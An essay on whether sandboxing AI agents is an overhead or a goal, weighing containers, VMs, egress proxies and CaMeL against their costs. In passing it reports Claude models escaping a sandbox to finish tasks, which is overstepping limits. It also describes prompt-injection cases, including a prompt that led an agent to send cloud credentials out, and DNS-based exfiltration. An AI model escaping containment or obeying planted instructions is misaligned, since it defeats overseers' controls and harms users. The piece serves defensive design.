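# Is isolating AI agents a cost to accept or a goal in itself?

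## What does it mean to call isolation a cost or a goal?

Isolating an AI agent means enforcing limits from outside the agent on what it can read, change or contact. Companies and developers apply these limits because agents now run commands, edit files and log in to other systems, often with nobody watching each step. But the limits also get in the way of the agents' work. Some people treat them as a drawback to minimize, and others as a requirement for every deployment. One could also argue that they are good in themselves. Which position to take is a question about value, and the answer affects how people build the systems.

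### An agent on a developer's laptop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A large language model receives the user's request along with descriptions of tools, such as a file editor or a command shell, and replies with a tool call. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then picks its next call. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when it reaches a step limit.

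Take a coding agent on a developer's laptop, with the job of upgrading an outdated library and getting the tests to pass again. Without isolation it has the developer's own access to the machine:

- Files. The project, but also everything else the account can open, including the SSH keys that log the developer in to servers.
- The shell. Any command the developer could type, and with it install scripts that strangers wrote.
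- The network. The agent needs the package registry and, usually, a model that runs on someone else's servers. It can also contact any other address on the internet.
- Credentials. A key that pays for calls to the model, and often a token for GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

An agent needs some access to do its job. Ghosh (2026) observes in *Tracekit Box* that the network that brings in packages can also carry data out, and that an agent that can read a key can send it anywhere. No one reviews most of what an agent does. Wang and Zheng (2026) estimate in *Sandlock* that a single task may run installs, tests and generated scripts dozens of times a minute.

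The agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has, whatever causes it to act. On the unprotected laptop, that means every file the account can alter, every file it can read and leak, and whatever the keys open elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the blast radius from the likelihood that something goes wrong. Isolation limits the blast radius. Model-level safeguards (training, instructions and classifiers) make harmful actions less likely, but they cannot rule an action out because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, the model itself interprets any security guidance in its instructions, so later text can override it.

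### What each kind of isolation stops

A sandbox is an execution environment that enforces isolation. The lightest type is a restricted process. The agent's commands run on the laptop like any other program, but the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a connection against a policy and blocks any that the policy forbids. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes sandboxes of this type in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

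How much such a sandbox stops depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Once on, it confines writing to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user adds, and it starts with an empty list of permitted internet domains. By default, commands can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) reports an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents in which fewer than 40% ran a sandbox, a figure he offers as anecdotal.

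A container gives the agent its own view of the filesystem and of running processes. The developer maps the project folder into it, and the agent can't see the rest of the laptop. But the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions. A bug in that kernel can let a program escape the container, and such escapes have happened, according to the University of Cambridge's guide for its own developers. Some operators add gVisor, a second kernel written as ordinary software, which intercepts the program's requests before they reach the host's kernel.

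A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes complete control inside it still has to break through virtualization enforced by the processor to reach the host. "MicroVMs" are stripped-down virtual machines that start fast enough for each job to have a fresh one. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes one developer's setup, which uses a container when the agent needs the graphics processor and a virtual machine for full isolation. The paper explicitly ranks the container as the weaker boundary.

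The ranking is less certain than this order suggests. Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers, but he considers the comparison with a restricted process on a Mac an open research question, because the Mac's kernel itself enforces a detailed policy. A carelessly configured container may well protect less than a strictly configured restricted process.

Even the strongest of these boundaries doesn't protect what is inside it from the agent. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the company acknowledges that a compromised agent could still damage those folders. If the virtual machine also has an open network connection, the agent could send the folders' contents to anyone.

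Egress control addresses that route by limiting where data can be sent from inside a sandbox. Typically the sandbox has no direct network connection, and its traffic goes to a proxy on the host, which checks the requested hostname against a list of permitted ones. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the laptop, which protects the laptop, from the boundary between the sandbox and the rest of the world, which protects the data inside and any outsiders the agent might attack. Each boundary depends on the other. Anthropic's announcement of the Claude Code sandbox explains that an agent with a confined filesystem but an open network could leak whatever it can read, such as SSH keys, while an agent with a filtered network but unrestricted filesystem access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

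Egress lists also have gaps. Looking up a hostname sends a message outside, and Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through such lookups. A more basic gap is that the list controls which hosts the agent can contact but not what it sends them, so an agent allowed to reach github.com can also upload files there. Anthropic learned this with Cowork, when someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers, which the list had to permit for the product to work.

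The remaining measure is to keep credentials out of the sandbox while still letting the agent use them. In Ghosh's system, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder for each key. When a request goes to the one service that the key belongs to, the proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key. The proxy blocks the placeholder in any other traffic it can read. The agent never has the real key, so it cannot leak it, but it can still do whatever the key permits at that service. For example, if a GitHub token allows deleting a repository, the agent can delete it without seeing the token.

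### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the dangers by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. A user may be malicious, or careless enough to tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and it expects more capable models to make fewer blunders but to find more unexpected routes around restrictions. Outside attackers can attack the runtime or the proxy by conventional means, or they can use prompt injection, placing instructions in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows against its user's interest. In the laptop example, a sentence in the new library's README file would be enough. Wang and Zheng, following earlier writers, describe the worst case as the "lethal trifecta", in which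 one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent upgrading the library without isolation has all three.

These sources overlap in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. One of its routine setup steps was to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the instruction, a trusting user delivered it and a cooperative model carried it out, so a safeguard had little to flag as out of place. A filesystem limit on the credentials file or an egress limit on the outside address would have stopped it. Prasakis's threat model accounts for this overlap by treating the agent as hostile, whatever its reasons.

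Isolation limits an agent whatever causes its behavior, but it limits users only when they act through the agent, and a developer who controls the settings can loosen them. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organization's administrators can therefore lock the sandbox on, though developers keep the access they already have in any other terminal.

### Three views of isolation

On the overhead view, isolation is a loss of usefulness, accepted only as far as the expected harm it prevents exceeds that loss. Calling isolation a "goal" instead of a "cost" could mean either of two things. The first is the requirement view, on which designers set a limit on the blast radius and then look for as much usefulness as that limit allows. Isolation still matters only for its effects on this view. Pirch and colleagues mean something close to this when they write of agents that "make security a primary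 design goal", which are products whose designers give up some flexibility for stronger protection. The second is the end-in-itself view, on which isolation is worth having even where it prevents no harm.

The overhead and requirement views give different rules for choosing a sandbox setting. Let *s* be a setting, *L(s)* the usefulness lost under it, *H(s)* the harm still expected under it (the sum of each possible mishap's probability times its damage), and *B(s)* the blast radius. Someone who holds the overhead view picks the setting with the smallest *L(s) + H(s)*. Someone who holds the requirement view chooses a ceiling *b* and picks the setting with the smallest *L(s)* among those where *B(s) ≤ b*. If no setting meets the ceiling, the deployment does not go ahead.

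*H* depends on the probability of misbehaviour, but *B* does not. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, the overhead calculation favours a looser sandbox, other things equal, while the ceiling stays the same. Whether to loosen the sandbox in such a case is the main practical disagreement between the two views, and people can disagree about it even if they agree completely about what isolation is for.

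The end-in-itself view differs from both over the kind of value that isolation has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and we can then ask what is good about that. Eventually the answers end at something that is good for its own sake, and the things earlier in the chain derive their goodness from it. In the laptop example, we stop the agent from reading the SSH keys so that nobody can trick it into sending them away. That matters because the keys open servers with customers' records on them, and those customers would suffer if the records leaked. Isolation here has instrumental value, the value of a means. On the end-in-itself view it has final value, so the questions could stop at isolation itself.

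Philosophers have often confused this contrast, between final and instrumental value, with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1996; first published in 1983) separates them. The first concerns whether a thing is good as an end or as a means, and the second concerns whether its goodness comes from its own properties or from its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake even though its value depends on the part it plays in their lives. Shelly Kagan suggests the same of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

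This makes the end-in-itself view easier to state and harder to dismiss quickly. Its defenders could say that limits on an agent have final value because of the agent's relationship to the people around it, without claiming that a sandbox would be good in an otherwise empty universe. They could even make that value conditional, since Korsgaard allows that people value some instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". A sandbox would then have final value as long as it works, even on days when nothing tests it, but would lose that value if it broke.

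Benefits other than safety do not make isolation an end in itself, because it is still valued for its effects. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, says that sandboxes make failures easier to diagnose and undo. In the notation above, these benefits lower *L(s)*, possibly below zero.

### Blocking the network

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex runs with network access off by default. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. We can't tell from either policy whether OpenAI sees isolation as a cost or a goal, because people with either view could choose the same settings.

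A developer who sees isolation as overhead first considers what blocking network access would stop the agent from doing, such as fetching a new library or looking up its documentation. She weighs that against the chance of a leak and the harm it would do. If the laptop holds customer data, she may well allow only a short list of hosts. For a hobby project on a machine without secrets, she would probably allow full network access. She would revisit both decisions when a more reliable model came out.

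Her colleague holds the requirement view, so he sets a rule before he asks how to upgrade the library. The rule might be that nothing from this laptop may reach a host that a person has not approved. He could then download the packages in advance, or use an arrangement like Ghosh's, in which a connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for someone outside the sandbox to approve it. He could also, as Wang and Zheng suggest, allow network access during installation but not during the tests that follow. He would keep the rule even if he read that prompt injection almost never works on the latest model, but he might make it stricter if he learned that an approved host accepts uploads from anyone.

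For both of them, the case for a block can disappear. If the agent runs on a spare laptop that holds no private data and connects only to a closed test network of dummy machines, there is nothing to steal and nobody to attack. The overhead calculation then gives no reason for a block, and the requirement is met without one. Someone who holds the end-in-itself view would still count the missing block as a loss, perhaps a small one that the convenience outweighs, and would have to explain what has been lost.

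## What does isolation cost in practice?

In practice, people measure the usefulness lost under a sandbox setting in milliseconds, unfinished tasks or hours of configuration, although *L(s)* represents it as one number. Different people also bear different losses. A developer might wait a quarter of a second for a container, while a security team might no longer be able to see what is running on a laptop.

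### Computing time

One of the earlier figures comes from IsolateGPT, which isolated the third-party apps connected to a language model and let them communicate only through interfaces with explicit permissions. According to Rashidi's (2026) survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, this added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries the developers tested. That is tolerable for an assistant that answers a few questions an hour, but a coding agent may start a new command every couple of seconds, so sandbox startup time matters more.

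Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a restricted process for Linux, for this kind of work. Fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read, go to the kernel, which enforces them at almost no cost. Only decisions that depend on what the command is doing at that moment go to a slower supervising program. On their workstation a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds inside Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without it. Docker, a common container system, was about 44 times slower. On those figures, an agent that ran thirty commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, would spend about eight seconds of every minute waiting for Docker and less than a fifth of a second waiting for Sandlock. (A developer could avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container open all day, but then every command would share that container's access.)

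Sandlock shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine. In their comparison table, Firecracker, a common microVM, takes around 100 milliseconds to start.

Returning to an earlier state has added more delay than starting up. Some agents try one change, run the tests, then return to an earlier state and try another. The sandbox then has to restore the files and the running programs together, and several products do this by saving and reloading a whole virtual machine. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that one such product, E2B, took about 1.1 seconds to save a state and 0.4 seconds to restore it. They also found that a single step changes on average only 12.2% of the running programs' memory and about 0.005% of the files. Their own sandbox, also called DeltaBox, saves only these changes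 while the agent is already waiting for the model's reply, and restores a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. In searches over real bug-fixing tasks, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with the older methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

Part of that gain comes from isolating attempts less from each other. E2B restores an entire virtual machine at each rollback, whereas DeltaBox keeps all the attempts at one task inside a single virtual machine and restores only the programs and files within it. A virtual machine still separates the agent from the host, and the weaker isolation between attempts seems a small loss when they all serve the same user and task.

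These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because each team measured its own system on its own workload. Rashidi finds that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with permission systems on a shared benchmark. Still, the delays of the newest sandboxes are hard to notice next to a call to a language model, which Wang and Zheng estimate takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

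### Unfinished tasks

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can access. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also limits what the agent's planner can read. It splits the agent into two language models. The planning model writes a short Python program from only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values such as a summary or a date. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

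*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The planning model writes the steps (find the notes, summarize them, send the summary to the colleague) without seeing the notes. An attacker's instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that mails the notes to someone else.

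CaMeL can't complete some tasks because it writes the plan before reading any untrusted data. An ordinary agent looks at each result before it chooses its next step. Under CaMeL, untrusted data can select between branches that the program already contains but can't create new ones, so the planning model has to account for every case in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in their notes, nobody could write the full plan before reading the list.

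Sources disagree on how many tasks agents fail because of isolation. Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for agents whose tools return untrusted data, some of it with planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance there as "comparable" to that of an agent without it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defense, reports a re-run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack. SecureClaw and a third defense, Progent, completed 59 each.

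I would not put much weight on either account alone.

SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their own test run, and the 30-task gap is between CaMeL and other defenses, so it doesn't show how many tasks an unprotected agent would have finished. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a direct comparison for a different system, in which an enforcement layer around Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points in its strict form and by 8.6 points in an interactive one.

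Newer work suggests that the loss in completed tasks shrinks as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and found that giving each agent its own CaMeL was not enough. In their demonstration, the first agent handled a planted instruction as untrusted data but then pasted it into a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% with a CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced the number of tasks completed, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest of the five tested. The tests included no policies on where data may go, so a deployment that adds such policies could lose more. Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers,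 also worked on CaMeL.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, TACIT, in which the agent writes its actions as code in the programming language Scala and the compiler rejects any program that could leak data marked as secret. The agent may apply a function to a secret document only if that function can't write a file, contact the network or affect anything else. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. This version had a token overhead of 1.88 times relative to the undefended agent (tokens are the units of text for which model providers charge). A version built on another system, Fides, had an overhead of 29.6 times because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

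AgentDojo may also be too easy a test. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that change more as the agent works. Several defenses that had kept GPT-4o's task completion above 50% on AgentDojo left it well below the undefended model's on the new tasks. The comparison includes model-level safeguards, so it doesn't measure the cost of isolation alone, but a design that plans in advance would probably have particular trouble with such tasks.

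### Human effort

Slowness was a minor complaint in the survey that Prasakis ran before building SideKernel, his microVM sandbox for the Mac. Of the 80 people who answered, 68 used coding agents, of whom 26 (38.2%) were running a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Only 4 of the 33 current and former users said that their sandbox was slow. They more often mentioned:

- setting everything up from scratch, including tools, logins and shell settings (8 people)
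- getting ports, local servers and network connections to work (8)
- sharing files between the sandbox and the computer (7)

Nine of the 26 current sandbox users had no significant difficulties. But six of the seven who had given up said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, so low adoption is only partly evidence that sandboxing takes a lot of effort.

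Prasakis recruited through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. He warns that the results do not generalize. A third of the agent users worked in security, and he suspects that sandbox adoption is much lower elsewhere. The survey may also undercount some sandbox use, since seven of the people who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. He wrote the questions himself, and the multiple-choice answers may have steered people toward the problems he had in mind.

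SideKernel removes some of this work. It makes the current folder available automatically, reuses the login on the Mac and forwards any port a program opens inside the sandbox. By Prasakis's own count, it passes 19 of 23 usability tests, the same as Docker's product for coding agents, while three other sandboxes pass 12. But some of the convenience comes from looser limits. He acknowledges that automatic port forwarding would let a malicious agent expose a harmful service to the host, and that the agent can destroy anything in the shared folder.

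### Lost visibility

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and alert the security team to suspicious behavior. Anthropic reports that when companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it.

Running an agent in a virtual machine keeps it away from the rest of the computer, but also prevents the company's monitoring software on the host from inspecting what the agent does. The virtual machine has its own kernel, so the software can detect only the single process that runs the virtual machine.

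As a remedy, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The delay matters most when an attack looks like normal work. Anthropic explains in the same account that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Other sandboxes can give users even less information. Of the five Prasakis tested, only Docker's listed the internet domains the agent had contacted.

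This drawback is easy to miss because it may not affect the person who chooses the sandbox. The employee does not notice when the security team loses evidence it may need to show that the company follows its own rules.

### Which costs engineering can remove

We can divide the lost usefulness into two parts, *L(s) = R(s) + W(s)*. *W(s)* is the usefulness that the task would still lose if the sandbox enforced the same limits but started instantly, needed no setup and ran without faults. This loss is inherent in withholding access. *R(s)* is the rest, which better engineering could remove.

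Start-up delays, slow rollbacks and most of the setup work belong to *R(s)*. Another example is that Cowork was at first unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start, which Anthropic fixed by moving part of the product outside the machine. Lost visibility is probably removable too, since a developer could limit what an agent can reach and still send the company a live record of its actions.

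The comparison is fair only if the limits stay the same. If a developer makes a sandbox more convenient by opening ports to the host, the developer has also loosened the limits, and some of the convenience comes from accepting more risk.

CaMeL leaves some tasks unfinished because its planning model writes a faulty program. A better model can write a correct one, which fits the trend that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. Other tasks go unfinished because the right steps depend on instructions in a document that the planning model isn't allowed to read. A better model doesn't help with those, so the user has to supply the steps or someone has to relax the restriction.

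### An agent that answers private mail

An agent that reads its user's private mail and sends replies shows how stubborn the inherent part can be. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses such an agent to explain a rule for developers. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two parts of the "lethal trifecta", here widened so that private data includes sensitive systems and external communication includes any change the agent makes. A mail agent needs all three, so every way of following the rule takes something from it:

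- If the agent reads only mail from trusted senders, a new customer's first message goes unanswered.
- If it has no access to private data, it can run in a test environment but can't work on the user's inbox.
- If it may write only to trusted recipients, it can't answer strangers. Otherwise a person has to check each draft.

*Agentic Email* describes someone who chose a strict form of human review. The agent can read the mail but not alter it, has no internet connection, and writes its drafts to a plain text file so that nobody can hide instructions in the formatting. This still saves the user some writing, but a person has to read every draft, and no reply goes out while that person is asleep.

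Under a CaMeL-style policy, some messages don't need the reviewer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a policy that lets the recipient's address come from an untrusted email but doesn't let untrusted text influence the subject or body. The agent could therefore reply "I'm away until Monday" to the sender, but it couldn't answer a question, because a useful answer would depend on the untrusted text of the email.

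Suppose we relax the policy so that a model without tools drafts the body of the reply, and the program sends it only to the original sender. If the model reads only that sender's message, a malicious sender can influence the reply but learns nothing private from it. But if the sender asks whether the user is free on Thursday, the model needs the calendar or earlier mail to answer, and the answer itself tells an outsider something private. A planted instruction could then get the model to put more of that material in the reply. A faster or more convenient sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the useful reply requires the same access that makes the leak possible.

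Splitting the work into stages helps only up to a point. Sandlock can run each stage with different permissions, so that the stage that reads strangers' mail has no network connection. But Wang and Zheng caution that Sandlock doesn't control the content passed between stages, and that the developer must still divide the work sensibly.

A designer can sometimes change the task instead. For scheduling, the agent could answer only "yes" or "no" to a proposed time, which leaks very little per message and needs no reviewer. This works because the reply needs less private information, but it would not work for a complaint whose answer draws on two years of correspondence. The user must then spend time checking the draft, have the agent skip the message, or accept the risk of a leak. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background processes in which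 human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

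## Why treat isolation as an overhead to keep low?

Nobody deploys an agent in order to confine it. The case for the overhead view starts from that fact:

1. People deploy agents for the work that the agents get done.
2. An agent gets work done by reading, changing and contacting things, so it needs access.
3. A restriction on access therefore removes some of that work, or makes it slower or more expensive.
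4. What a restriction gives in return is protection from harm.
5. So a restriction is worth having only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the value of the work it costs.

*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, cites work in which limiting contact between agents reduced their exposure to malicious prompts that spread from one agent to the next. The same limits also made the agents less efficient at working together.

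The conclusion applies to each restriction separately, so a developer who accepts it needs a reason for each one. Someone with the end-in-itself view denies step 4, because they think isolation provides something besides protection. Someone with the requirement view can accept the first four steps but deny that comparing costs is the right way to choose.

### From passwords to agents

Security researchers made this argument about people long before anyone made it about agents. Lampson (2009), in *Usable Security*, describes security as risk management: balancing the loss from breaches against the money and time spent preventing them. The loss is the chance of a breach times the expense of dealing with it. Prevention takes some money, but mostly it takes the time people spend on passwords, warnings and workarounds. He observes that a computer with no network connection is probably secure enough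 for most purposes but isn't very useful. He warns that people get less useful work done when an organization forces tight security on them, and that the usual result is paralysis, followed by weak security that nobody complains about until there is a crisis.

Lampson also suggests less burdensome substitutes for locking things up. Burglars leave most houses alone because they might go to jail, and the financial system relies mainly on being able to undo a transaction. He thinks access can be generous where people can reverse the damage or punish whoever caused it. That is a good argument for letting a coding agent edit a project freely, since the developer can restore an earlier version in seconds. The argument doesn't extend to letting the agent read customer records, because nobody can undo a leak.

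Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, quantified the same idea. He took an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and supposed that each victim loses ten hours sorting it out, which averages about 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Advice to inspect every web address would take each user 365 minutes a year to follow if it took a minute a day. Even if the advice stopped phishing completely, users would spend 164 times as much time following it as they saved. Herley concludes that people who ignore such advice are behaving rationally.

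He blames security experts' habits of treating users' time as free and describing the worst case when users care about the average one. If a fraction *p* of users fall victim each year, the worst case is 1/*p* times as bad as the average, or about 270 times as bad for phishing. Someone who holds the overhead view can similarly object that an agent's blast radius, the damage it could do with its access, is a poor guide to the damage it will probably do.

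But the comparison with agents is imperfect, because inspecting a web address takes a person's attention every time, whereas a sandbox mostly uses machine time once somebody has set it up. Herley could also estimate *p* because phishing catches hundreds of thousands of people a year, but a company that runs a few agents has no such record.

### How much access the work needs

*Why sandboxes suck* (Werner, 2026) supports step 2 with examples from software work. If a PDF looks wrong, the agent needs a program that renders PDFs. If a test fails only when a particular package is installed, the agent has to install that package, and if a bug appears only in one browser, it needs that browser. A provider that offers the agent an imitation shell with a handful of commands has to predict every such need, which Werner thinks nobody can do.

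Werner uses "sandbox" for these cut-down environments, but not for virtual machines, which his company, Freestyle, sells. He favors isolation, and would put a complete Linux machine behind a strong boundary and let the agent install anything inside it. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the distinction he draws is useful. A limit at the edge of the machine protects everything outside it, while a missing tool inside the machine may protect no one and still cause the agent to fail a task. He accepts that a lightweight environment is fine for running one short function, and he includes network policy among the limits that agents need.

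Some evidence counts against step 2, or at least against a careless reading of it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. Removing a privilege that an agent never uses doesn't reduce the work it gets done, so on the overhead view even a small risk justifies removing it. The overhead view therefore supports least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, whenever that need is clear.

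Werner's point about prediction makes that harder to apply. An administrator can look up which privileges an agent has used but not which ones it will need, and a privilege unused in ninety-nine tasks may be essential to the hundredth. An estimate of a restriction's overhead should therefore include its effect on work that nobody has thought of yet. The size of that effect depends on how easily the agent can get more access when it needs it.

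Anthropic adds that restricting agents gives up more useful work as they improve. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic credits it with making its developers more productive. It argues that once agents can do the work of a person or a team, not deploying them means losing so much that the balance tips heavily toward adoption. But it limits this argument with the condition "as long as products can be made safe", and in April 2026 it held back the model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too high.

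Choi's model gives a reason to doubt that better agents always tip the balance toward deployment. In the firms he has in mind, more capable AI comes with broader access, because the firm's controls haven't caught up. A breach then does more damage too. Let *α* be how widely the firm deploys AI, *θ* how capable the AI is, *μ* how well the firm has prepared its own processes, *λ* how severe a breach is for a given amount of access, and *d* what the firm spends on security. Its profit is

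(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

The first two terms are the value of the work minus the cost of reorganizing the firm around it. The third is the chance of a breach times the damage. If *λθ* is at least 1 and the firm picks the best *d*, its best level of deployment is *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

Suppose *μ* is 5 and *λ* is 4. The firm deploys 3 units of AI at capability 1, only 2 at capability 4, and 3 again at capability 9. Deployment falls at first because each improvement in the AI adds more to the security burden than to the value of the work. If better access controls and containment reduce *λ* to 1, deployment no longer falls, and it rises from 5 units at capability 1 to 6 at capability 4. Choi's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't claim that capability and access always grow together. But it shows that a firm that cares only about profit can have a strong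 interest in limiting damage.

### A price for every task

An invented example shows how the calculation works. A company's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day. Isolation adds 5 cents a task for computing and waiting. It also makes one task in a hundred fail, and because a finished task is worth $20, those failures cost an average of 20 cents a task. The total is 25 cents a task. A breach would cost $500,000, and isolation prevents 90% of breaches.

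Let *p* be the chance of a breach on any one task without isolation. The company gains from isolation if

*p* × 0.9 × $500,000 > $0.25

which means that *p* has to exceed about 5.6 in ten million, or one breach in 1.8 million tasks. This is the overhead view's rule of minimizing *L(s) + H(s)*, applied to a choice between two settings. With the sandbox off, the company loses no usefulness and expects $500,000 × *p* of harm per task. With it on, the company loses $0.25 and expects a tenth of that harm.

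A rough guess at *p* is often good enough. If the company thinks the risk is around one in 100,000, isolation saves $4.50 a task, eighteen times its price, and would still be worth buying if that estimate were ten times too high. At one in 100 million, isolation saves less than half a cent a task, far less than it costs. The decision is in doubt only when the estimate is fairly close to the threshold.

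The price matters as much as the risk. If a better sandbox halved the number of failed tasks, isolation would cost $0.15 a task and the threshold would fall to about 3.3 in ten million. People with the overhead view therefore have a good reason to pay for better sandboxes. As the price falls, their own rule tells them to isolate in more cases. (The measured costs of sandboxes vary so much between kinds of work that $0.25 should not pass for typical.)

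### One breach in five years

At 1,000 tasks a day, the agent takes almost five years to complete 1.8 million tasks. Without isolation, a company at the threshold would therefore expect about one breach every five years, which makes it very hard to learn from experience whether isolation is worth paying for.

If the company left isolation off, it would have about a two-in-three chance of a year without a breach even if its risk were twice the threshold. To be 95% confident that the risk is below the threshold, it would need around 5.4 million tasks without a breach, which would take nearly 15 years. By then it would have replaced the model and most of the tools several times, and attackers would have changed their methods, so the early years would be poor evidence about the current risk.

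This is a serious problem for the overhead view, and the writers it draws on admit it. Lampson writes that the loss and the cost are both usually unknown and that people rarely try to estimate them. Herley complains that nobody knows how often weak passwords lead to a compromised account.

The company can measure one of its numbers, the share of breaches that isolation prevents, much faster. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes an expected-loss check that credits a control only with what live tests have shown. Testers plant unsafe attempts, count how many the control stops, and use the lower end of the statistical range. By that standard, stopping all of 29 planted attempts would be enough to support the claim that isolation prevents 90% of breaches. A team could run that test in days, but the result is valid only if the planted attempts resemble real ones.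 The check also takes as given how often unsafe attempts occur and how large the loss from each one is, and planted attempts can't measure either.

A successful pilot is also weak evidence that a control works. In Srivastava's invented example, an agent pays refunds, 1% of its actions are unsafe, each unsafe action that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 refunds a day, the expected annual loss without any control is $219,000, so the pilot meets the limit even if the control does nothing. At 1,644 refunds a day, the expected loss rises to about $1.2 million, and the control has to stop 75% of unsafe actions. The company's reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they would stop only 31% of all unsafe actions. A sandbox doesn't run out of capacity like this, because it applies the same limits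 to every task, but one that has only been through a small pilot may be just as untested.

Isolating an agent can also produce evidence sooner than running it without isolation. A sandbox that logs blocked connections records how often the agent tried to make connections it wasn't allowed to. Most of those attempts will be harmless, but the company can examine dozens of them in a month, whereas a company without isolation can only count breaches. Someone who treats isolation as an overhead could reasonably start with strict settings and loosen them as the logs accumulate.

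When the numbers are missing, other people set a limit in advance instead of calculating. A defender of the overhead view can answer that whoever sets the limit still has to decide how much work to give up for it, and that a rough estimate is enough in many cases. That answer is fair when the estimates are far from the threshold, but near it the company is guessing.

### How much protection to buy

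The example treats isolation as either on or off, but a company can usually buy more or less protection. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds without further protection, *D* the expected loss if every attack succeeded, *z* the amount spent, and *S(z, v)* the probability of success after spending it. The net benefit is

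[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *D* − *z*

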